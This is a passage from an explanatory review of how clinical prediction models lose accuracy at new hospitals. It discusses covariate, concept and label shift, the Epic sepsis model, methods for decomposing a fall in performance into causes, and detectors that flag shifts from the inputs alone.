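| Readmitted within 30 days | 43% | 28% | 33% | 21% |
| Average age | 45.7 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Median stay (days) | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Odds ratio, each extra day | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.013 | 1.010 |
| Odds ratio, anxiety | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Risk if a 30% patient had stayed 20 days longer | 23% | 30% | 36% | 34% |

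Longer stays were associated with fewer readmissions at Massachusetts General but more at Brigham and Women's and Faulkner. The 95% interval for Massachusetts General doesn't overlap with those for the other two hospitals. This suggests concept shift, meaning that P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the predictors, differs between the hospitals.

The inputs differ too, so Ren and colleagues tried importance weighting, which they call inverse probability weighting. They trained a logistic regression to estimate the probability, p, that a patient with given inputs came from the target hospital, then weighted each source patient by p/(1 − p). Almost none of the AUROCs or F1 scores improved substantially, and some got worse.

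As with the miscalibrated heart monitors, weighting can't correct a difference in P(Y|X). Massachusetts General's long-stay patients came back less often than its other patients, so a model trained on its data will treat a long stay as a good sign at Brigham and Women's too, however the patients are weighted.

Concept shift is the better explanation for the opposite signs, though a misspecified model could also produce them. This kind of logistic regression fits a single slope to length of stay. If risk first fell and then rose with length of stay at every hospital, the slope would depend on whether most patients had short or long stays. P(Y|X) would then be the same everywhere, and weighting should help because the model would be misspecified. Ren and colleagues suggest such a U-shaped curve for Massachusetts General, with most of its patients on the falling part. But the typical stay at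 Brigham and Women's is even shorter, so its slope should also be negative, and it is positive. A U-shaped curve also can't explain the results for anxiety, which is a yes-or-no input. Its odds ratio is clearly below 1 at Massachusetts General and slightly above 1 at McLean, the two hospitals with the most data.

The cause is less clear. Ren and colleagues suggest that some patients with milder symptoms at Massachusetts General went home too soon and relapsed, while patients with severe illness benefited from longer treatment. Transfers might also have contributed, because the study merged hospital stays only if their dates overlapped. A short stay at Massachusetts General followed a day later by admission to McLean, a specialist psychiatric hospital, would count as a readmission, and nobody has checked how often this happened.

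A random forest trained at McLean did transfer well, ranking Massachusetts General's patients by readmission risk almost as well as that hospital's own random forest. Apparently a flexible model can capture a pattern in length of stay that holds at both hospitals, even though their logistic regressions differ. The McLean model may still have underestimated these patients' risks, because readmission was about one and a half times as common at Massachusetts General as at McLean.

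### How easily can a classifier tell two hospitals apart?

In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) reached a different conclusion about covariate shift. They used records from intensive care units across the United States to predict whether patients would die, which of eight conditions they had, and how many more days they would spend in intensive care. They compared 7 to 16 hospitals, depending on the task.

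To measure how much the inputs differ, researchers pooled the patients of two hospitals at a time and trained a classifier to predict each patient's hospital from the inputs alone. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean the classifier did no better than chance. The average across pairs of hospitals was 0.94, so two hospitals were usually easy to tell apart.

In the toy diabetes example, this number doesn't show whether the model's predictions are correct. Sites A and B differ in how many people have a high HbA1c (30% and 10%), and a classifier using only HbA1c to tell them apart would have an AUROC of 0.60. Adding height, an irrelevant input, raises it to 0.75, although the model's predictions are correct at both sites. A and D differ only in the risk at a high HbA1c, so the classifier scores 0.5 even though the model is wrong at D.

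Tuwani and Beam gave their classifier hundreds of inputs calculated from 20 clinical variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, ethnicity and nurses' scores. A habit such as how often nurses record a temperature could be enough to identify a hospital, so a high AUROC for the classifier is weak evidence that a prediction model will fail at another hospital.

Models usually performed worse at the target hospital, with a drop in 87% of the tests for predicting death, 98% for the eight conditions and 58% for length of stay. Tuwani and Beam attribute this to covariate shift, but a fall in AUROC could equally come from concept shift or a harder case mix. Nearly every pair of hospitals had a high classifier score, so the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

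Tuwani and Beam's main evidence comes from conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For death, the set can be "dies", "survives" or both. The method uses patients with known outcomes to set the size of these sets, so that the sets contain the right answer for, say, 90% of new patients from the same population. They compared the ordinary method with a version that applies importance weights to the source patients.

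| | Deaths | Eight conditions | Days left in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests below 90% coverage, unweighted | 63% | 78% | 60% |
| Tests below 90% coverage, weighted | 5% | 27% | 10% |
| Average size of the set, unweighted | 1.31 | 4.85 | 7.9 |
| Average size of the set, weighted | 1.64 | 6.81 | 34.0 |

Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift is the main difference between the hospitals because weighting mostly restored coverage, but the size of the weighted prediction sets makes this doubtful. An average size of 1.64 means that for at least 64% of patients, the set included both death and survival and so could not be wrong. Larger sets raise coverage whatever causes the errors, including concept shift. To support their conclusion, Tuwani and Beam would need to show that unweighted sets of the same size miss the true outcome more often.

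### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies draw conflicting conclusions about covariate shift, but their results are compatible. Ren and colleagues used weights to retrain a model and tested whether its predictions improved. Tuwani and Beam left the model unchanged and used weights to estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. A method can widen its prediction sets enough to cover most outcomes without predicting any of them more accurately. Both studies' results are consistent with hospitals that differ in both P(X) and P(Y|X).

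An earlier study found that several of the best available methods for coping with dataset shift failed to improve predictions of death at new hospitals, according to Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. The study used the same intensive-care database as Tuwani and Beam but, like Ren and colleagues, looked for better predictions.

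Tuwani and Beam's weighted sets could still be useful, because a doctor who sees "dies or survives" knows not to rely on the model for that patient. But the 90% coverage guarantee assumes covariate shift, and Tuwani and Beam acknowledge that their method may not handle concept shift or label shift. They suggest these shifts may explain its poorer results for the eight conditions.

### Why the same record can mean a different risk

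Models failed at new hospitals long before machine learning became common. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which failed on data from elsewhere. Researchers who repeated the work at three sites blamed differences in the conditional probabilities, which in a model of Warner's type are the chances of each symptom in people with each disease, or P(X|Y).

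Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of failure into two groups. Developers can avoid the first group, which includes overfitting and training on information that doctors won't have when they need the prediction. The second group comes from how hospitals produce their data. They suspect that the second group causes many of the failures, but they know of no experiment that compares the two.

A heart attack illustrates the second group. Heart muscle suddenly dies, usually because a clot has blocked an artery. This releases enzymes into the blood and often causes chest pain. Lasko and colleagues assume that this causal chain works the same way everywhere. But a model's inputs are laboratory results, billing codes and notes, which also depend on the hospital's instruments, staff, habits and financial incentives. In their notation, C is the true causes, E the true effects, O what the hospital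 records, and Y the event being predicted. P(Y|O) differs between sites, although P(Y|C,E) is the same at all of them.

A model that used eye scans to decide which patients to refer to a specialist had an error rate of 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another. Its developers had built it in two parts, one that turns a scan into a map of tissue layers and one that uses the map to decide on referral. They retrained only the first part on scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3%. This worked because the new scanner changed how tissue appeared in the image but not how tissue related to disease.

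Prognosis is harder to fit into this scheme. Two patients with identical hearts may have different chances of survival if one is at a hospital that treats heart attacks faster. P(Y|C,E) then differs between the sites too, unless C includes the treatment a patient will receive later.

Lasko and colleagues also reinterpret the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received intensive treatment. Its developers had trained it to predict survival with normal hospital care, then used it to judge who could safely go home. In this view, the main fault was the change of purpose, which would have been dangerous even at the hospital that supplied the data.

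### Which tests doctors order, and when

A test result exists only if somebody ordered the test, and doctors usually order tests because something worries them. Jeanselme and colleagues call this pattern of who gets observed, how and when "clinical presence", and they call a difference in the pattern between two places "clinical presence shift".

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis. Doctors at the first hospital order a lactate test, which helps detect sepsis, only when they are worried about a patient. They order it for 80 of the 100 who develop sepsis and 120 of the 900 who don't, so the risk of sepsis is 40% for patients who had the test and 2.5% for the rest. The second hospital tests nine out of ten patients on arrival, regardless of how they look, so the risk is 10% with or without a test. A model that was trained at the first hospital and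 uses "lactate ordered" as an input would predict about 363 cases at the second instead of 100.

The patients are equally ill at both hospitals, but the first hospital tests 20% of them and the second tests 90%. The recorded risk among tested patients also differs, at 40% in the first hospital and 10% in the second. Jeanselme and colleagues therefore describe clinical presence shift as a combination of covariate shift and concept shift in what the hospital records.

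Even if the pattern of test orders is hidden from the model, the test results still come from a selected group of patients. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this with 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival. They had no data from a second hospital, so they compared patients admitted on weekdays with those admitted at weekends, when doctors order fewer tests for some patients.

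DeepJoint's developers trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on the same number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. The "transfer loss" is the difference in C-index between the two versions. The C-index is like the AUROC but also accounts for when patients die. For deaths within seven days, the transfer loss was 0.032 for a neural network that didn't use the timing of tests or which tests were missing, and 0.015 for one that took this information as an input. It was 0.014 for DeepJoint, which also has to predict when the next tests will happen and which they will be.

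The result is evidence against assuming that removing the traces of doctors' decisions makes a model safer to move. DeepJoint tied on the overall measure with the model that simply adds those traces as inputs, so the result doesn't show that DeepJoint is better. The standard deviations were 0.009 to 0.017, as large as many of the differences between models. Weekend patients may also be sicker, and two hospitals could differ far more than weekdays and weekends do at one hospital.

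Even within one hospital, the variables associated with sepsis can differ between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine hospital services and found that 95.1% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a significant association in all nine services. Small samples can miss real associations, so these percentages probably exaggerate the differences.

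### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have tested the Epic Sepsis Model more widely than most clinical prediction models. Epic Systems, an American supplier of health-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays found an AUROC of 0.63. At the usual alert threshold, the model identified only a third of patients with sepsis.

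The fall was partly due to the University of Michigan team testing the model on a different, harder task, as well as on different patients. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

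Later tests found large differences even between hospitals in the same network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine networked hospitals, and a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across all included studies. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. The correlation with the sepsis rate depends mostly on two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56, and it is weak among the other seven.

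In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses gradient boosting and can be trained on a hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, using the same definition of sepsis throughout (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
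|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that identifies 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

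The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version scored higher at all four health systems. But each system had trained the new version locally, so the study doesn't show how well it would work at a hospital that hadn't.

The sites still differed after local training. Michigan misses 40% of cases at its threshold of 14, and would miss more at Emory's threshold of 37. The lower AUROCs in Michigan and Oregon may partly reflect case mix. More of their patients developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict. Their patients also stayed longer, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so those without sepsis had more chances to trigger a false alarm.

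The last row of the table is an example of clinical presence. Hospitals differ in how fast they draw and process blood, and the model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour without a blood count. This removed nearly a third of the sepsis cases in Michigan from the test, and the published AUROC doesn't include them as misses.

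The definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance nearly as much as the choice of hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the new version at Mass General Brigham, the health system in the readmission study, and tested it against three standard definitions on the same 198,494 visits. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, a range nearly as wide as the one between the four health systems.

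Dutta and colleagues also checked how much the model depends on what doctors already suspect. For the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall. It didn't fall when they kept only the scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order. Part of the fall may have occurred because the set of patients in the analysis changed. But if the model does rely on signs that doctors are already worried, its accuracy at another hospital will depend partly on how early the doctors there become worried and which tests they then order.

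## How much of a fall in performance comes from each kind of shift?

A model may perform worse at a new hospital because more of the patients there have outcomes that are hard to predict, or because patients with the same inputs have different risks. Researchers who have outcomes from both hospitals can estimate how much each contributes to the fall in performance. The estimates depend on how they divide the fall between the two causes, so two sound methods can give different results for the same records.

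### Three terms instead of one

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the change in a model's average error into three terms. For example, suppose the toy diabetes model moves from site A to a new target, site F. Fewer people have a high HbA1c at F than at A, but those people have a higher risk than people with the same HbA1c at A, so covariate shift and concept shift occur together.

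| | A (source) | F (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high HbA1c | 30% | 10% |
| Risk if HbA1c is high | 20% | 35% |
| Risk if HbA1c is low | 2% | 2% |
| Average squared error, high HbA1c | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
| Average squared error, low HbA1c | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Average squared error, everyone | 0.0617 | 0.0426 |

The average error falls by 0.0191, but the model still predicts a 20% risk for people at F whose risk is 35%, and it predicts 38 cases per 1,000 people when there are 53.

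To isolate the effect of the different risks, researchers must compare the two sites' errors for the same mix of patients. Cai and colleagues build this mix from the inputs that are common at both sites. If p(x) is the share of source patients with inputs x, and q(x) the share at the target, the shared distribution is

s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. For a high HbA1c the formula gives 0.30 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.075, and for a low one 0.70 × 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.394. After scaling, 16% of the shared population has a high HbA1c.

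Write R_A(x) and R_F(x) for the model's average error at inputs x at each site. The three terms are

1. Σₓ s(x) R_A(x) − Σₓ p(x) R_A(x)
2. Σₓ s(x) [R_F(x) − R_A(x)]
3. Σₓ q(x) R_F(x) − Σₓ s(x) R_F(x)

The first and third change the inputs and keep the risks fixed, so they measure covariate shift. The second does the reverse, so it measures concept shift.

| Step | Share with high HbA1c | Risks | Average error | Change |
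|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | 30% | A's | 0.0617 | |
| 1. Move to the shared inputs | 16% | A's | 0.0421 | −0.0197 |
| 2. Switch to F's risks | 16% | F's | 0.0565 | +0.0144 |
| 3. Move to F's inputs | 10% | F's | 0.0426 | −0.0138 |

Concept shift raises the error by 0.0144. Covariate shift lowers it by more than twice as much, because F has more people with a low HbA1c, whose outcomes are easy to predict. The total change in error therefore hides the increase from concept shift.

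Cai and colleagues treat the split between the two covariate-shift terms as somewhat arbitrary, but a large third term can indicate that the target site has kinds of patients the source site lacks. If a heart failure model trained only on men does badly on women, the third term includes the whole error. This is true even if women's risks differ from men's, because the source site has no women for comparison.

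### A classifier supplies the weights

Counting the people in each group is easy with one yes-or-no input, but with 20 inputs hardly any two patients are alike. Cai and colleagues therefore pool the records and train a classifier to predict which site each patient came from. They then weight each source patient by the predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target patient by the predicted probability of coming from the source.

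A pool contains 1,000 people from each site, of whom 300 from A and 100 from F have a high HbA1c. The classifier gives anyone with a high reading a 25% chance of coming from F (100 in 400), and anyone with a low reading a 56% chance (900 in 1,600). When A's people are weighted by these probabilities, the 300 with high readings count as 75 and the 700 with low readings count as 394, so high readings again make up 16% of the total. Weighting F's people by their probabilities of coming from A (75% and 44%) also gives 16%. If one site supplies more records than the other, a further adjustment corrects for the difference.

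These weights never exceed 1, so they are steadier than ordinary importance weights. If 1% of source patients and 30% of target patients have a high HbA1c, ordinary importance weighting counts each high reading 42 times as much as a low one, compared with about 2.3 times under these weights.

The method effectively uses fewer patients when the sites are easy to tell apart. If the classifier is nearly always right, almost every weight is close to zero, and the concept-shift term depends on a few unusual patients. The American intensive care units that Tuwani and Beam compared come close to this, with an average classifier AUROC of 0.94.

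Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records, using shifts they had built in. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, leaving education out of the inputs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method correctly attributed much of the fall to concept shift, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

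Another test applied a model trained only on people aged 25 or under to the general population. This time the third term accounted for most of the fall in performance. When the training data included older people, but too few of them, the first term grew.

### More error does not always mean worse predictions

The concept-shift term measures a change in error, which can occur even when the predicted risks are correct. At site F, people with a high HbA1c have an average squared error of 0.25, which is 0.09 more than at site A. If the model gave them the correct risk of 35%, the error would still be 0.2275, because an outcome with a 35% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance. The model's incorrect risk estimate therefore accounts for 0.0225, a quarter of the increase, and retraining on the same input could remove no more than that.

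The concept-shift term can even have the wrong sign. If the risk at F were 5% instead of 35%, the model would overstate these people's risk fourfold, but their average error would fall from 0.16 to 0.07 because nearly all of them would stay healthy. The term would then be −0.0144, which looks like an improvement. Comparing predicted with observed cases at the target site would reveal the model's wrong risk estimate whether the true risk were 35% or 5%.

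### Shapley attribution

The three-term method uses one choice of common ground. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the change in performance among distributions by averaging over the possible orders in which they could change. SHAP uses the same arithmetic to divide a single prediction among its inputs.

The change in error from A to F can be split by changing the inputs and the risks in either order. If the inputs change first, the error falls by 0.0281, and the change in risks then adds 0.0090. If the risks change first, the error rises by 0.0270, and the change in inputs then lowers it by 0.0461. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −0.0371 for covariate shift and +0.0180 for concept shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler split that uses only the first order,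 in which the inputs change first.

| Mix of patients used to compare risks | Share with high HbA1c | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's | 10% | −0.0281 | +0.0090 |
| Shared distribution | 16% | −0.0335 | +0.0144 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 20% | −0.0371 | +0.0180 |
| Source's | 30% | −0.0461 | +0.0270 |

Each of the four rows adds up to −0.0191, and all four are correct. Concept shift adds 0.09 to the error for each person with a high HbA1c, so its total depends on how many such people the comparison includes. A statement such as "60% of the fall came from concept shift" means little unless the method is named. The effect of concept shift has the same sign in every row here, but the sign could differ between rows if the risks rose for some patients and fell for others.

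Shapley attribution can divide a fall in performance among more than two causes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues start with a causal graph and treat each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, as a separate mechanism that may or may not have changed. In a graph where age affects vital signs and both affect survival, the method could attribute separate parts of the fall to changes in the age distribution, in vital signs at a given age, and in survival given both. It estimates the model's performance for every combination of changed and unchanged mechanisms by weighting source patients, then averages the effect of changing each mechanism across those combinations.

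The method needs the correct graph, and the data can't show which graph is correct. For example, sites A and C differ by label shift, and the average error is 0.0511 higher at C. If the graph has an arrow from diabetes to HbA1c, the method attributes the entire 0.0511 to the change in prevalence. If the arrow points the other way, the method attributes 0.0439 to concept shift and 0.0072 to covariate shift from the same records.

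The method also assumes that the records include every variable in the graph and that the source site has every kind of patient found at the target. Drawing a graph for dozens of clinical variables is hard, and *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that researchers without one can only guess how the shift in a single variable arose. A wrong guess can attribute a large share of the fall in performance to a shift that never happened.

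### Three uses in medicine

Zhang, Singh and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model at four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. Earlier work had found only small falls in performance in this setting, so they removed some older patients from the training data to produce a larger fall.

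The average squared error rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age. After the researchers added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the few Southern patients, alone or combined with the other patients, worked less well. The method evidently found the shift that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Nobody knows the correct attribution for the other 70%, and the researchers acknowledge that their weights make the estimates vary.

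In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used Shapley attribution to estimate how much differences in images and in experts' outlines each reduced the performance of models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They had scans of 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven experts. They measured performance with the Dice coefficient, which is the degree of overlap between two outlines. When they trained a model on one expert's outlines and tested it on another's, differences between the experts accounted for an average loss of 7.4%, and differences between the images for 1.6%. When they moved a model to a new centre, the images accounted for 6.5% and the outlines for 2.6%.

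These averages fit what the researchers had changed in each experiment. However, the two larger averages had standard deviations of 8.9% and 9.1%, so an attribution for any one pair could be far from the average. The team has not yet checked the method on artificial scans for which the true causes are known.

The third case comes closest to the hospital comparisons in the previous section. Singh and colleagues moved a model for unplanned readmission from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1%. They used their method, SHIFT, to find groups of patients for whom accuracy had fallen by more than a chosen amount, and then to test which inputs could explain the fall. They found that covariate shift had cut accuracy by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the target patients.

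Of the 27 inputs, the number of emergency department visits best explained the loss from both covariate shift and concept shift. This suggested that the variable might mean different things at different hospitals, because a change in meaning alters both a variable's distribution and the risk at each of its values. The team therefore checked this input first and found that the hospitals had extracted the visits differently. After the team corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any group.

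### Which shifts dominate in benchmarks?

In 2023, two teams compared shifts across many tabular datasets and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues used census and traffic records, mostly from different American states and cities. They applied the three-term method to 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction gives 80%.

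| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tabular data because tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. For example, two people with the same job and education may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ. Clinical records also leave out many variables, but none of these tasks involves predicting a disease. The count also covers only large drops in performance, so it doesn't show that concept shift is the most common kind in general.

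The other benchmark, TableShift, comes from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) and has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, about half of them medical. Across tasks and models, the fall in accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how common the outcome was, but it had no clear relation to the paper's measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

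None of TableShift's medical tasks compares one hospital or region with another, which limits what can be learned from it about shift between hospitals. The sepsis task separates patients by length of stay, the diabetes task by race and the hypertension task by body mass index. Four tasks have markedly larger changes in prevalence than the rest, and they concern schoolwork, college completion, home loans and health insurance.

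Accuracy also depends on prevalence, so a change in accuracy is weak evidence of the type of shift. The toy diabetes model never predicts a risk above 50%, so at that threshold it flags nobody, and its accuracy equals the share of people without diabetes. That share is 92.6% at A, 96.2% at B (covariate shift from A) and 85.2% at C (label shift from A).

Some of the same shifts may therefore have different labels in the two benchmarks. Label shift usually changes the risk for a given set of inputs, so a method that separates only changes in inputs from changes in risk will classify most label shift as concept shift. In the move from A to C, which is pure label shift, the three-term method attributes 86% of the extra error to concept shift.

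Gardner and colleagues also found that changes in the models' predictions were almost perfectly correlated with covariate shift. They suggest that covariate shift might cause the falls in accuracy that prevalence doesn't explain, but stress that this needs more analysis. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a fixed model's predictions can change only if its inputs change, whether or not the predictions become less accurate.

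*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why the labels overlap. A difference between sites in one unrecorded variable, such as excess weight in the earlier example, can cause several kinds of shift at once. The paper reports evidence that such hidden causes are common in real benchmark data. Where they are present, a correlation between lost accuracy and one kind of shift doesn't rule out the others as causes of the loss.

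*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) later tested XGBoost and TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained for tables, on nine datasets from the two benchmarks. Both models were more accurate under covariate shift than under concept shift, as theory would predict. However, the covariate-shift and concept-shift datasets contain different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others even without a shift.

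### A risk score for American veterans

A hospital without a causal graph or a three-term decomposition might look for inputs that have shifted a lot and that the model relies on. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, tried this for a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people. The score uses logistic regression to predict whether a person will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The study follows the score over time, but the same procedure could compare two sites.

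The developers trained the model on data from 2016, and Kolla and colleagues applied it to each year up to 2020. The AUROC was stable, but among the veterans the model ranked in the top 10%, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, equivalent to 18,288 more false positives.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers measured how far each input had shifted, in standard deviations, and plotted this against the input's odds ratio in the model. A large shift in an input with a strong effect would be a likely cause. Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably, including clinic visits, telehealth use, hospital stays, blood pressure and albumin, a blood protein. The researchers then retrained the model on the 2016 data without the suspected inputs, first leaving out all of them and then one type at a time, but this did not reduce the drift.

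Nearly all of the drift came from a fall in prevalence, from 3.8% to 3.0%, so removing inputs could hardly have helped. The score is a percentile rank, so a cut-off at the 90th percentile always flags a tenth of veterans, even when fewer of them are at risk. If that tenth had still contained 48.4% of all cases, as it did in 2016, the fall in prevalence alone would have cut positive predictive value to 14.4% and raised the false positive rate from 8.5% to 8.8%. The observed figures for 2020 were 14.3% and 8.8%.

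That leaves the question of why there were fewer cases. The shifted inputs are an unlikely explanation, as the yearly figures show.

| Date of score | December 2016 | December 2018 | December 2019 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Went into hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Positive predictive value, top 10% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |

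The average prediction was the same in 2020 as in 2016, even though outcomes became less common. It should have fallen too if veterans had simply become healthier in ways that the inputs recorded. The timing doesn't fit that explanation either, because most of the fall in positive predictive value had happened by the 2019 scores, while most of the shift in inputs took place between the 2019 and 2020 scores.

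Both facts point to concept shift, in which veterans with the same recorded inputs became less likely to go into hospital or die. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They mention the pandemic, when many people avoided hospitals, as one reason for the lower prevalence. But the 90 days after a December 2019 score ended in March 2020, so the pandemic can explain only part of that year's fall. A change in how hospital stays were recorded may also have contributed.

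The plot of shifts against odds ratios could not have shown any of this, because one axis describes the inputs, the other describes the model, and neither measures the current risk for patients with given inputs.

### Does a large covariate shift mean a large concept shift?

A new site can measure covariate shift immediately, but it needs its own outcome data to measure concept shift. If the two tended to be of similar size, the site could use covariate shift to estimate concept shift. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) looked for such a link in *Beyond reweighting*, using data from two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses on subjects such as moral judgment.

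They first used data from one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for differences in participants' age, gender, education, income and political views. The adjustment often didn't bring the prediction any closer to the real result. Their 95% prediction intervals, calculated on the assumption of covariate shift alone, contained the real result much less than 95% of the time. Even carefully matched experiments therefore differed in ways that the recorded inputs didn't capture.

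They then compared the sizes of the two shifts on a common scale. For covariate shift, they divided the difference between the sites' averages for each input by that input's standard deviation, then combined the results into a typical value. For concept shift (which they call conditional shift), they took the part of the difference in outcomes that the inputs didn't explain and divided it by the standard deviation of the unexplained part at the source site. Covariate shift was larger than concept shift in most pairs of sites, and the two tended to rise together. Prediction intervals that assumed concept shift was no larger than covariate shift covered the real results reliably and were much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst case.

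The move from A to F fits the pattern. The share of people with a high HbA1c falls by 20 percentage points, or 0.44 standard deviations. The extra risk at F adds 1.5 percentage points to the prevalence, or 0.06 standard deviations of the unexplained part. Site D is an exception because it has the same inputs as A but a risk of 30% instead of 20% at a high HbA1c, so its covariate shift is 0 and its concept shift is 0.12.

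Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences raise or lower the frequency of each kind of person at a site. These influences don't depend on whether a trait is recorded, so recorded and unrecorded traits shift by similar amounts. The researchers limit their conclusion to sites that try to do the same thing and differ by accident, excluding cases in which one site deliberately recruits different people or changes the procedure.

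Hospitals often differ in those ways. A specialist centre selects its patients, and a hospital that changes its definition of sepsis changes the outcome without changing its patients. The study includes no clinical prediction models, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with hospital records before relying on the limit in hospitals.

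## Can harmful shifts be recognised before outcomes are known?

A hospital that starts using a prediction model has its patients' inputs on the first day, but it may wait weeks or years for their outcomes. Researchers have therefore built detectors that raise an alarm based on the inputs alone, or on quantities a model calculates from them. These detectors can miss harmful shifts, and they often raise alarms for harmless ones.

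### What the inputs cannot reveal

Suppose sites B, C and D each check whether their share of people with a high HbA1c differs from site A's. They use 1,000 people from each site and a standard statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate.

| | B (covariate shift) | C (label shift) | D (concept shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with high HbA1c (30% at A) | 10% | 34% | 30% |
| Chance of an alarm | nearly 100% | about 50% | 5% |
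| Predicted cases per 1,000 | 38 | 81 | 74 |
| Actual cases per 1,000 | 38 | 148 | 104 |

The alarm is almost certain to go off at B, even though every predicted risk there is correct. At D, where the model predicts 30 too few cases, the alarm is no more likely to go off than if nothing had changed. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the inputs at D have exactly the same distribution as at A.

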